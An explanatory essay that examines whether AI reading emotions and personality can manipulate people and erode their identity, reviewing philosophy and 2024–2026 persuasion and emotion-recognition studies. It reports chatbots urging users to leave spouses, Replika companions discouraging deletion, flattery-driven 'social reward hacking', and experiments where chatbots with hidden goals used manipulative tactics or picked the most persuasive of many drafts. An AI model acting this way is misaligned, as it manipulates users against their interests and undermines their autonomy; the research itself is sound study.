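# Can AI that reads and manipulates emotions threaten people's identity and sense of purpose?

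## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Many AI systems now infer something about users' feelings, character or habits from what they write, say and do. Since the late 2010s, historians, social theorists and computer scientists have warned that such systems could use these inferences to manipulate people, and that over months or years this could weaken people's sense of who they are and what they live for. The warning covers chatbots, which are conversational programs built on large language models (AI systems trained on text to produce language). It also covers AI companions, which are chatbots people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and recommender systems, which choose and order what people see online.

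Suppose a man feels lonely in his relationship and spends an hour most evenings with a chatbot. One night he asks it whether he should leave his partner. The chatbot can draw on months of his messages. It might ask what he has already tried and set out some considerations on each side, or it might reply that his partner has never understood him the way it does. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites similar replies, in which chatbots told people to leave their wives. Four things have to happen for the full warning to come true in this man's case.

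1. The system reads him. It infers from his messages that he is lonely, and perhaps that he wavers most late at night.
2. It uses the reading to influence him, so that he believes or does something he otherwise would not have.
3. The influence is manipulative: it gets round his reasoning or weakens it.
4. The influence lastingly changes his identity or his sense of purpose. He comes to think of himself as someone no human being could love, say, and still thinks so a year later.

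To show that the system reads the man's emotions, a researcher would compare its inferences with an independent measure, such as his own account of his mood or a standard questionnaire, and check that they are more accurate than a guess from his age and the time of day. Testing influence requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to talk with the chatbot or not. Emotional reading adds to that influence only if a chatbot with access to people's feelings sways them more than the same chatbot without that access. To establish manipulation, someone has to examine the chatbot's method, because a changed mind looks the same whatever changed it. To show a lasting change in identity or purpose, researchers would have to measure both before the man started using the chatbot and again months later, and compare him with similar people who never used it.

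Success at one step is little evidence of success at the next. A program could guess moods accurately without affecting what anyone does. It could also change many people's minds by supplying facts, without reading anyone's feelings.

### Where the claim comes from

The commercial side of the argument comes from Shoshana Zuboff, an American business scholar who calls the trade in personal data "surveillance capitalism". In the definition quoted in *The goal is to automate us* (2019), it "unilaterally claims human experience as free raw material for translation into behavioural data". Companies use some of the data to improve their services and turn the rest into predictions of what people will do, which they sell. Zuboff adds that competition drove these companies to seek increasingly revealing data, including voices, personalities and emotions. She says they then began steering behaviour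 because predictions are most reliable when companies can bring about what they predict.

That gives companies a motive to read and steer people, but it doesn't show that they succeed in affecting them. The concept is also very broad. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) share much of Zuboff's worry but call the concept "too big to wield surgically".

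The best-known version of this warning comes from a speech that Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, gave at Davos in January 2020 (World Economic Forum, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, 2020). Harari's formula was that biological knowledge times computing power times data gives the ability to "hack humans". He said that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves "can manipulate our feelings and decisions, and can ultimately make decisions for us" (*World Economic Forum AI can hack us danger*). In an interview with Nautilus, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he said that such a system could sell a person anything, "whether a product or a politician", but he also thought that handing over some decisions, such as driving, would be a very good idea. The formula is more a slogan than a model, since it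 has no units and doesn't specify how much control a given amount of data provides.

Harari has since moved the warning from data in general to chatbots. In August 2026, *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (凤凰网, a Chinese news portal, 2026) reported his view that AI companions will be especially persuasive because they learn a user's personal history and find the user's "emotional buttons" over hours of daily conversation. A month earlier, *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026) quoted him as saying that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath".

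Harari makes a separate argument about identity. According to InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), he told an Oxford audience that people's relationship with themselves consists largely of words and inner stories, and that AI will produce more and more of those words. If people identify with machine-made thoughts, he argued, then machines control their identity. He added that such thoughts are not bad in themselves, so long as people stay free with regard to them. This reasoning leaves out emotional manipulation, so it applies as much to a user who picked up ideas from a scrupulously honest assistant as to one whom an AI companion had flattered for a year.

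Kirk and colleagues, a group drawn mainly from Oxford, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, come closest to connecting the steps. They start from alignment, the project of getting AI systems to do what they ought to do, which often means following their users' goals and preferences. They argue that in a long relationship with an AI, the user's preferences shift, and so does the user's judgment of whether the AI is meeting them. The system then influences the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Kirk and colleagues therefore reject engineers' usual assumption that users' goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of the system. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI system while taking this mutual influence into account.

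Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system is built to maximise while defeating the purpose behind it. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social version, a system uses relational cues, such as flattery or professed closeness, to shape what a person wants and perceives. This gains it short-term reward (longer conversations, more disclosure, better ratings) while harming the person's long-term well-being. If the man's chatbot tells him that he is right and his partner is cold, he may well rate the answer highly and stay another half hour. Kirk and colleagues think the process may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then there is no attacker to look for.

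They also describe dilemmas within a single person, and the lonely man faces all of them. Should the chatbot comfort him tonight or press him to do something hard that he would be glad of next year? How can he keep his choices his own when the chatbot advising him has been shaping his preferences for months? When does its company start to crowd out other people's?

Kirk and colleagues make a case for research and report no experiment. They point to real behaviour, such as companions on the Replika app discouraging users from deleting it, but say that the drift of preferences and identity under AI influence has received "surprisingly little empirical attention", and that much of the scientific knowledge about people and computers comes from single sessions. The same is true of a more recent statement of the concern, *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira,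 Shergill and Laban, 2026). It calls for urgent attention to chatbots that simulate empathy, but describes habits formed with them as "potentially reshaping" behaviour and social connection, a weaker claim than the one in its title.

### What counts as manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. Influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried. Some vulnerabilities are common to nearly everyone, such as the habit of following the crowd, while others are specific to one person, such as a particular fear, a debt or a bad month. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who advertises only to people suspected of having depression, and only at the hours when they are thought to feel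 worst.

The definition fits that advertisement well, but not much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people still call them manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the manipulator has probably tried to hide the strategy and failed. That reply fits AI companions poorly, because a companion that tells the man how lonely it will be if he logs off is hiding very little, and this is the kind of message that worries people.

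Noggle groups the rival accounts of manipulation into families. One holds that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. Another treats it as trickery that leads a person into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation, like guilt when one has done nothing wrong. A third treats it as pressure, which makes refusing unpleasant but falls short of force. Trickery explains Iago's hold over Othello, and pressure explains the teenager who nags for a phone, but neither account explains both. A definition that included every non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would count graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and dressing up for a date as manipulation. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover all the cases.

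El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give a usable definition of manipulation by AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They treat manipulation as part of persuasion, which they define broadly as influence that shapes beliefs or actions and that a person could in principle resist. An AI system's output is manipulative if it is likely to convince people to change or harden their beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making in the process. This definition doesn't require secrecy or intention, so it leaves aside the dispute over whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone.

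Applied to the man's question about his partner, the main forms of influence look like this.

| Form of influence | How it works | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Remind him that last month he wrote that he wanted to try counselling, and ask what has changed |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases or feelings in a way that weakens reasoning | Press the case for leaving when his messages show that he is drunk and upset |
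| Deception, a special case of manipulation | Plants a false belief | Invent a statistic that couples like his never recover |
| Coercion | Penalises the alternatives until only one reasonable option remains | Threaten to send his messages to his partner unless he leaves |
| Nudging | Alters how a choice appears and leaves every option open | Put "book a counsellor" first among the suggested next steps |

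Some nudges are manipulative and others are not. Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. They don't count a nutrition label as manipulation, but they think a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative if it puts the salad at eye level and hopes nobody will notice why they took it. Defenders of nudging answer that some food has to be at eye level, and a chatbot likewise has to list its options in some order. Noggle is unpersuaded. He writes that passengers on a packed train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that this does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

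An emotional appeal is not necessarily manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information. If a chatbot asks the man to picture the empty flat and he feels grief, he has learned something relevant to his decision. He learns nothing relevant if the chatbot makes him feel dread far out of proportion to his situation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurred in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

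### Harm in the method and harm in the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm is the harm in the manipulative method itself, which fails to respect a person's capacity to decide. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. On their account, rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

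Philosophers disagree about the reverse case, in which a bad method has a good result. Susser and colleagues maintain that even well-meant manipulation harms people, because it leaves them unable to understand their own motives. Noggle describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend stops her with a manipulative tactic. Noggle finds it plausible both that the friend did no wrong on balance and that an honest way of helping would have been better. This suggests that the method matters morally even when the good result outweighs it. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book Noggle discusses, denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to put one another at ease.

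The distinction determines what experimenters measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures process harm by how often a model produces manipulative cues, and outcome harm by how much people's beliefs and behaviour change compared with those of people who only read information cards. It calls the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change. For the same reason, any study that reports only changed minds provides evidence about the second step of the chain but not the third.

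Proof of manipulation doesn't establish the fourth either. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation undermines autonomy, the capacity to make decisions that are meaningfully one's own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to test for it. Claims about identity and purpose need at least as much care, since people regularly fall for sales tricks without any change in who they are.

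### How psychologists measure identity and purpose

Even specialists use "identity" loosely. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, found six different framings of the self and noted that many of the papers treated the concept abstractly and vaguely. The review's broadest definition of the self is "an individual's internal concept of who they are". Psychologists have narrower concepts that they can measure with questionnaires.

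Self-concept is what a person believes about their own traits, abilities and roles. Researchers often measure it by asking people how well words such as "outgoing" or "reliable" describe them. If a man rates himself as warm in January and cold in June, the content of his self-concept has changed.

Self-concept clarity is how clear, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about themselves are, whatever the content of those beliefs. Researchers usually measure it with a twelve-item scale that the psychologist Jennifer Campbell and colleagues published in 1996. Agreeing with the item "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another", for example, lowers the score. Content and clarity can change separately. A man who becomes convinced that he is unlovable has a worse self-concept but may have a clearer one.

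A sense of purpose means having aims that a person finds worth pursuing and that give their life direction. Carol Ryff's widely used measure of psychological well-being has six parts, one of which covers purpose in life with items such as "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them". Michael Steger's Meaning in Life Questionnaire measures something slightly wider, whether a person's life makes sense to them. It scores the presence of meaning separately from the search for it, and one item on presence is "I understand my life's meaning".

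All of these scales rely on self-reports, which is a weakness here. A cult recruit, for example, may report a clear identity and a strong purpose. A falling score would be evidence that a person's identity or purpose is eroding, but a steady or rising score would not show that the person's aims are still their own.

When researchers measure a change matters as much as which scale they use. A questionnaire taken ten minutes after a conversation may record a mood, or a wish to be consistent with what the person has just typed. To call a change lasting, researchers need to find it again weeks or months later, preferably when the person is no longer using the system. A passing shift can still do permanent damage. If the man leaves his partner during one bad week, the relationship may be over even after his mood lifts. That is a serious outcome harm, but it is not yet a change in who he takes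 himself to be.

Noggle's article also shows how strong the fourth step's claim is. Philosophers who write about free will discuss "global manipulation", the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind, which they usually imagine as the work of brainwashers or neurosurgeons. Ordinary manipulation includes guilt trips and well-timed compliments. The warning about AI is, in effect, that enough ordinary manipulation, tailored to one person and kept up for years, could approach global manipulation. Noggle notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are connected.

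AI may also threaten people's sense of purpose without manipulating them. *Harari warning from Davos 2026* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports Harari as arguing that people who define themselves by their ability to think in words will see that identity collapse, because AI is already better with words than they are. Similarly, a translator whose profession gave her life direction could lose that direction if she were replaced by a system that had never talked to her or detected her emotions. Her loss would not be evidence that AI manipulates people, and a law against manipulative chatbots would not help her.

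## How well can AI systems read a person's emotions and character?

Some AI systems infer people's feelings by classifying signals from the face, voice or body. Others, including most text chatbots, infer them from what a person writes and does.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) describes how a face classifier works. Its makers collected 247,292 video clips of faces from YouTube and asked raters in India to tick every emotion word that fitted each clip. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then learned to predict the raters' choices. It finds the face in each frame, converts the frame into about a thousand numbers, tracks how those numbers change over up to a second, and produces a score for each of 30 labels. A high score for boredom means that raters would probably say the face looks bored, whether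 or not the person is actually bored.

Voice software learns from listeners' labels in much the same way, and listeners often disagree. In MSP-Podcast 2.0, a collection of recorded speech, at least five people labelled each of 267,905 clips. According to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026), their labels varied widely on 26% of the clips in one test set and 34% in the other. Those clips hardly have a correct answer for the software to learn.

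A developer can give a language model the transcript of a conversation and ask for the user's most notable emotion. Because the model uses content as well as tone, it may take "she hasn't rung since Sunday" as a sign of worry, even though the line contains no emotion word. Behaviour also provides clues, such as the time of day someone writes or a sudden change from long messages to short ones.

If the chatbot has a memory, these clues accumulate. After six months with the man who is unsure about his relationship, the chatbot could have a record of his quarrels, drinking, money worries and sleepless nights, and of the replies that kept him talking. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), the director of a university centre on AI and the mind recalls that GPT-4 offered to write a personality description, based on past chats, to share on social media. The essay says the chatbot also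 used the chat history to give accurate results on several standard personality tests. This is one person's judgement of their own profile, and people are easily impressed by descriptions of themselves.

### Do faces reveal feelings?

Affective computing is the study of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate emotions. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field in a 1995 paper and set out its research programme in a 1997 book. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva, which sold software for analysing faces and voices. Large technology companies followed, including Microsoft, which offered a service that it said could detect anger, contempt, fear and other states in video of a face. Microsoft described the facial expressions of these states as universal.

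Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues challenged the premise of such products in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. They argued that a scowl indicates anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people who aren't angry rarely do (specificity).

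The evidence for reliability was weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the expected facial movements and measures of the emotion was 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Most studies didn't report how often people made the same face without the emotion, so nobody could properly assess specificity. In one study of 55 winning judo fighters, only eight gave the kind of smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

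Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they object to reading emotion from the face alone, without considering the situation. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression takes on a different meaning once the viewer learns that she had just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. Heart rate and other bodily measures don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another either.

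Part of the earlier confidence in reading emotions from faces came from photographs of people posing. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) points out that someone who pulls a disgusted face on instruction may feel no disgust. A viewer or program that labels the picture "disgust" has agreed with other viewers but hasn't detected a feeling. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* reports that even professional actors use different facial movements to portray the same emotion.

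The best evidence that faces carry information about feeling comes from Cowen and colleagues, some of whom worked at the emotion-AI company Hume AI. They showed people 2,185 short videos and recorded 45,231 facial reactions. When they used one person's recording to predict how viewers in that country felt on average, the correlation was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When they averaged many viewers' reactions to each video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. A film studio could therefore learn a lot from a test audience's faces, but one person's face reveals little, even in this study, where the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively.

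The gap between how people look or sound and how they feel also limits voice software. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on outside observers' labels and compared their predictions with speakers' own ratings. On unscripted monologues, agreement was close to zero for how calm or excited speakers felt and about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the passages that mattered most to the speaker. This is important for AI companions because users tell them about such personal subjects. The result needs to be replicated, though, because a language model chose those passages and the same model then made some of the best predictions.

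*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared emotion recognition from faces and from words. Twenty people talked with an Alexa-based agent and reported how they felt. Software that analysed their faces matched their reports 23.8% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing. It usually labelled people who said they felt attentive as disgusted, presumably because concentration looks stern. A language model that analysed their words was right 45% of the time. It recognised 12 of 14 cases of happiness but missed most cases of calm and attention.

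### What do emotional-intelligence tests measure?

Language models do much better on written tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies, many of whom were students. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new test questions, which were about as difficult for human participants as the originals.

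In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Psychologists base the correct answers to these tests on theories of emotion or experts' judgments. A high score therefore shows good general knowledge of which situations produce which feelings and how people can handle those feelings.

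Reading a real user is harder. The test question gives everything relevant about Alfonso in a couple of sentences, and he has no feelings beyond those the situation implies. The man with the chatbot may leave out the quarrel that upset him, say he is fine, or feel relief and dread together. A model can answer correctly about Alfonso by predicting what a typical person would feel, but it has to identify what the man actually feels, even if nobody else would feel it in his place. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) adds that one of these tests assumes Western norms for showing feelings and checks whether a model can name an emotion, not whether its response would help anyone.

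Scores fall in later tests that remove some of these advantages. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 480 questions in English and Chinese. In English, the best model recognised 60% of openly expressed emotions but only 38% of hidden ones. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior felt a sense of grievance, but the official answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. A reader could reasonably defend the models' answer, so some of their apparent errors may reflect the test's fine distinctions.

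The models did worse than people on speech. *EmoS* (2026) reports scores of 54% for both GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 85% for people and 26% for random guessing. Both models were well behind the state of the art when the results appeared in August 2026.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on real users. Eleven Americans held 200 conversations with chatbots on subjects such as friends, money and politics. As they talked, they marked changes in their feelings, choosing from 20 emotion words. Eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations turn by turn and predicted those marks.

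The models scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed emotions and wrong guesses. Exact matching is strict when the list includes near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous", but no model scored above 0.28 even with partial credit for close answers. The models did worse with the five participants who had a mental health diagnosis than with the other six. If that holds in larger groups, chatbots are least accurate at reading the users who most worry regulators and clinicians.

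Lubrano and colleagues also tested whether background knowledge helps by giving the models each participant's mood before the conversation and a psychological profile covering personality, well-being, anxiety, depression and sleep. Most models' overall performance didn't improve. A chatbot's long memory of a user may therefore help it read how they feel at a particular moment less than one would expect from the amount of data.

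### How accurately can a chatbot judge personality?

Personality changes more slowly than mood, so a system has longer to infer it. Most studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Earlier researchers predicted these traits from Facebook likes and tweets. More recent ones ask a language model to read a text and estimate how its author would score on a questionnaire.

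*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' personality ratings with questionnaire scores, which were usable for 518 of the adults. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. After allowing for matches that would occur by chance, agreement was close to zero. Better models and longer questionnaires might give higher figures, because the models tested were fairly small ones from 2025 and a ten-question personality test is a rough measure.

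Zhu and colleagues ran one model several times on the same interviews, and it gave nearly the same scores each time. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, so a user who gets the same personality profile from a chatbot twice still doesn't know whether it is right. More text helped up to a point. Correlations were lowest for very short extracts and highest for medium-length ones, with no further gain from using the whole interview.

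A chatbot does better if it can ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model held a guided conversation with each participant, and its scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a 50-item questionnaire, depending on the trait. Participants rated the two profiles as equally accurate, about four out of five, even for traits on which they differed significantly. People may therefore find a profile accurate when it isn't, which is a reason for caution about the Nautilus essay and the AI-written profiles that many users have posted online.

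To see what such correlations mean for one person, suppose a chatbot gives the man a score of 60 for conscientiousness. The average is 50, and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. If the chatbot's scores correlate with questionnaire scores at *r*, the best estimate of his questionnaire score is 50 + 10*r*, which is close to the average when the correlation is weak. The standard deviation around that estimate is 10 × √(1 − *r*²). If the scores follow a bell curve, this gives the following results.

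| Correlation | Best estimate of his score | Range containing 95% of people like him | Chance that he is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 50 | 30 to 70 | 50% |
| 0.25 (best trait in the interviews) | 52.5 | 34 to 71 | 60% |
| 0.58 (best trait in the guided chats) | 55.8 | 40 to 72 | 76% |
| 0.80 (for comparison) | 58 | 46 to 70 | 91% |

At 0.25, the chatbot's estimate reveals almost nothing about him. He could be among the least or the most organised people in the country. A guided chat makes it reasonable to bet that he is more organised than average, but it doesn't give a precise picture of his character.

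The same weak correlation is worth more to a company with many users. If the company sorts a million people into above and below average on a personality trait at a correlation of 0.25, it will place about 580,000 correctly, compared with 500,000 by guessing at random. An advertiser could profit from that difference if matching messages to personality persuades people.

### How much accuracy does influence require?

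Harari warns that a system can manipulate people if it understands them better than they understand themselves, so the control he describes depends on accurate reading. These results give little support to the idea that current systems understand individuals that well. But a system can influence people without understanding them, by trying many replies and keeping those that work.

Suppose a company shows one farewell message to 10,000 users and a different one to another 10,000. The share of users who keep chatting is 50% after the first message and 52% after the second. A difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such tests, so the company can safely adopt the second message without knowing whether it works through guilt, curiosity or politeness. Software can run the same kind of trial on a single user by recording which replies keep that person talking.

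Results from the 2026 tests also suggest that responding well to people doesn't depend on naming their feelings. Lubrano and colleagues found that how models ranked on recognising emotions was largely independent of how they ranked on predicting which reply a user would prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting preferences, choosing correctly in 65% of pairs, but hardly stood out at naming emotions. In the tests by Lv and colleagues, Kimi K2 ranked first of nine models for emotional conversation in English and GPT-5 ranked eighth, although GPT-5 scored higher on recognising and reasoning about emotions.

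Trial and error is limited because it needs frequent feedback. The man says goodnight to his chatbot most evenings, so software could soon learn which replies keep him from logging off. But he may decide only once whether to leave his partner. To steer that decision, a system would have to rely on what had worked with other people or read him more accurately than the tested models read their users.

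## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

Most experiments on how AI influences people concern persuasion in general, which includes honest argument. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment designed to test manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of flip cards, and the others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Both the cards and the chatbot presented a one-sided case. The chatbot also had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to support a policy. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave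 it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their roughly three-dollar bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

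The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. In the policy experiments, of the card readers who started on the opposing side, 174 switched and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. Among people who talked with the chatbot that had only a goal, 232 switched and 276 did not, for odds of 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 means that the chatbot and the cards did equally well. In the table, "n.s." means that the difference between the chatbot and the cards was not statistically significant.

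| Outcome | Chatbot's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became much stronger | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 (n.s.) |
| | Goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 (n.s.) |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | Manipulate | 1.34 | 1.20 (n.s.) | 1.07 (n.s.) |
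| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.16 (n.s.) | 1.05 (n.s.) |
| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.52 | 1.16 (n.s.) |
| | Goal only | 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.38 | 1.02 (n.s.) |

The figure of 4.76 for finance is high largely because the cards had little effect there. The manipulative chatbot made 49% of people in the finance experiments much surer of the view they already held, which was less than the 56% in policy and 59% in health. The cards did this for only 17% of their readers in finance, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. The chatbot was, however, most effective in finance at getting people to switch sides.

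On health, the chatbot given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views (50% against 58%), and neither version of the chatbot had a detectable effect on what people did. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical subjects made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were written as reviews by other users.

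A second AI model searched the chatbot's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it was only given a goal. Yet the two kinds of instructions did not produce significantly different results on any of the four policy outcomes. People changed their minds less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged another group or cast doubt on people's usual sources of information. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The counts are also rough, because the second model was right about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones.

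The experiments show that a chatbot with a hidden goal can influence people, even when it is instructed not to deceive them. They can't show how much of that influence came from manipulation, because no group talked with a chatbot that argued openly and honestly for the same option. The size of the effects also varied by country, and participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure.

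### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one side of one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

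Of the instructions the researchers gave the models, the most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that relied more on psychology did worse than the plain instruction. One recast the issue in terms of the person's moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgment and draws out the person's own experiences. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot.

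Many of these claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims passed fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of producing so many claims, because a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. A person who hears 25 claims in nine minutes, a third of them false, has been both rationally persuaded and manipulated, and can't check which claims are true.

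A company might use trial and error to keep people chatting, and Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a more systematic version for changing opinions. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. Commercial models gained less than a point. Anyone with modest computing power could copy the method, and it needs no information about the person beyond the conversation.

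Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Supplying facts about the issue, which was among the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy, which raised it by 23.7 points, let the chatbot combine all the techniques, including emotional appeals, small commitments and concrete plans for when to act.

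The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, though with only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, the studies could have missed a moderate link. But the chatbot also changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. If personal decisions follow the same pattern, a chatbot could more easily get the lonely man to leave his partner if he already half wanted to than make him want to in the first place.

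### Does it help to know the person?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that AI influences people much more strongly when it knows about them, as the warning about emotional AI claims it does. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on the same information plus nine details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling models to use facts added about five times as much as personalisation did on average.

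Other researchers have found tailoring effective. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages generative AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In a later experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic demographic information about its opponents. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports one study in which personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones, and another in which they did not.

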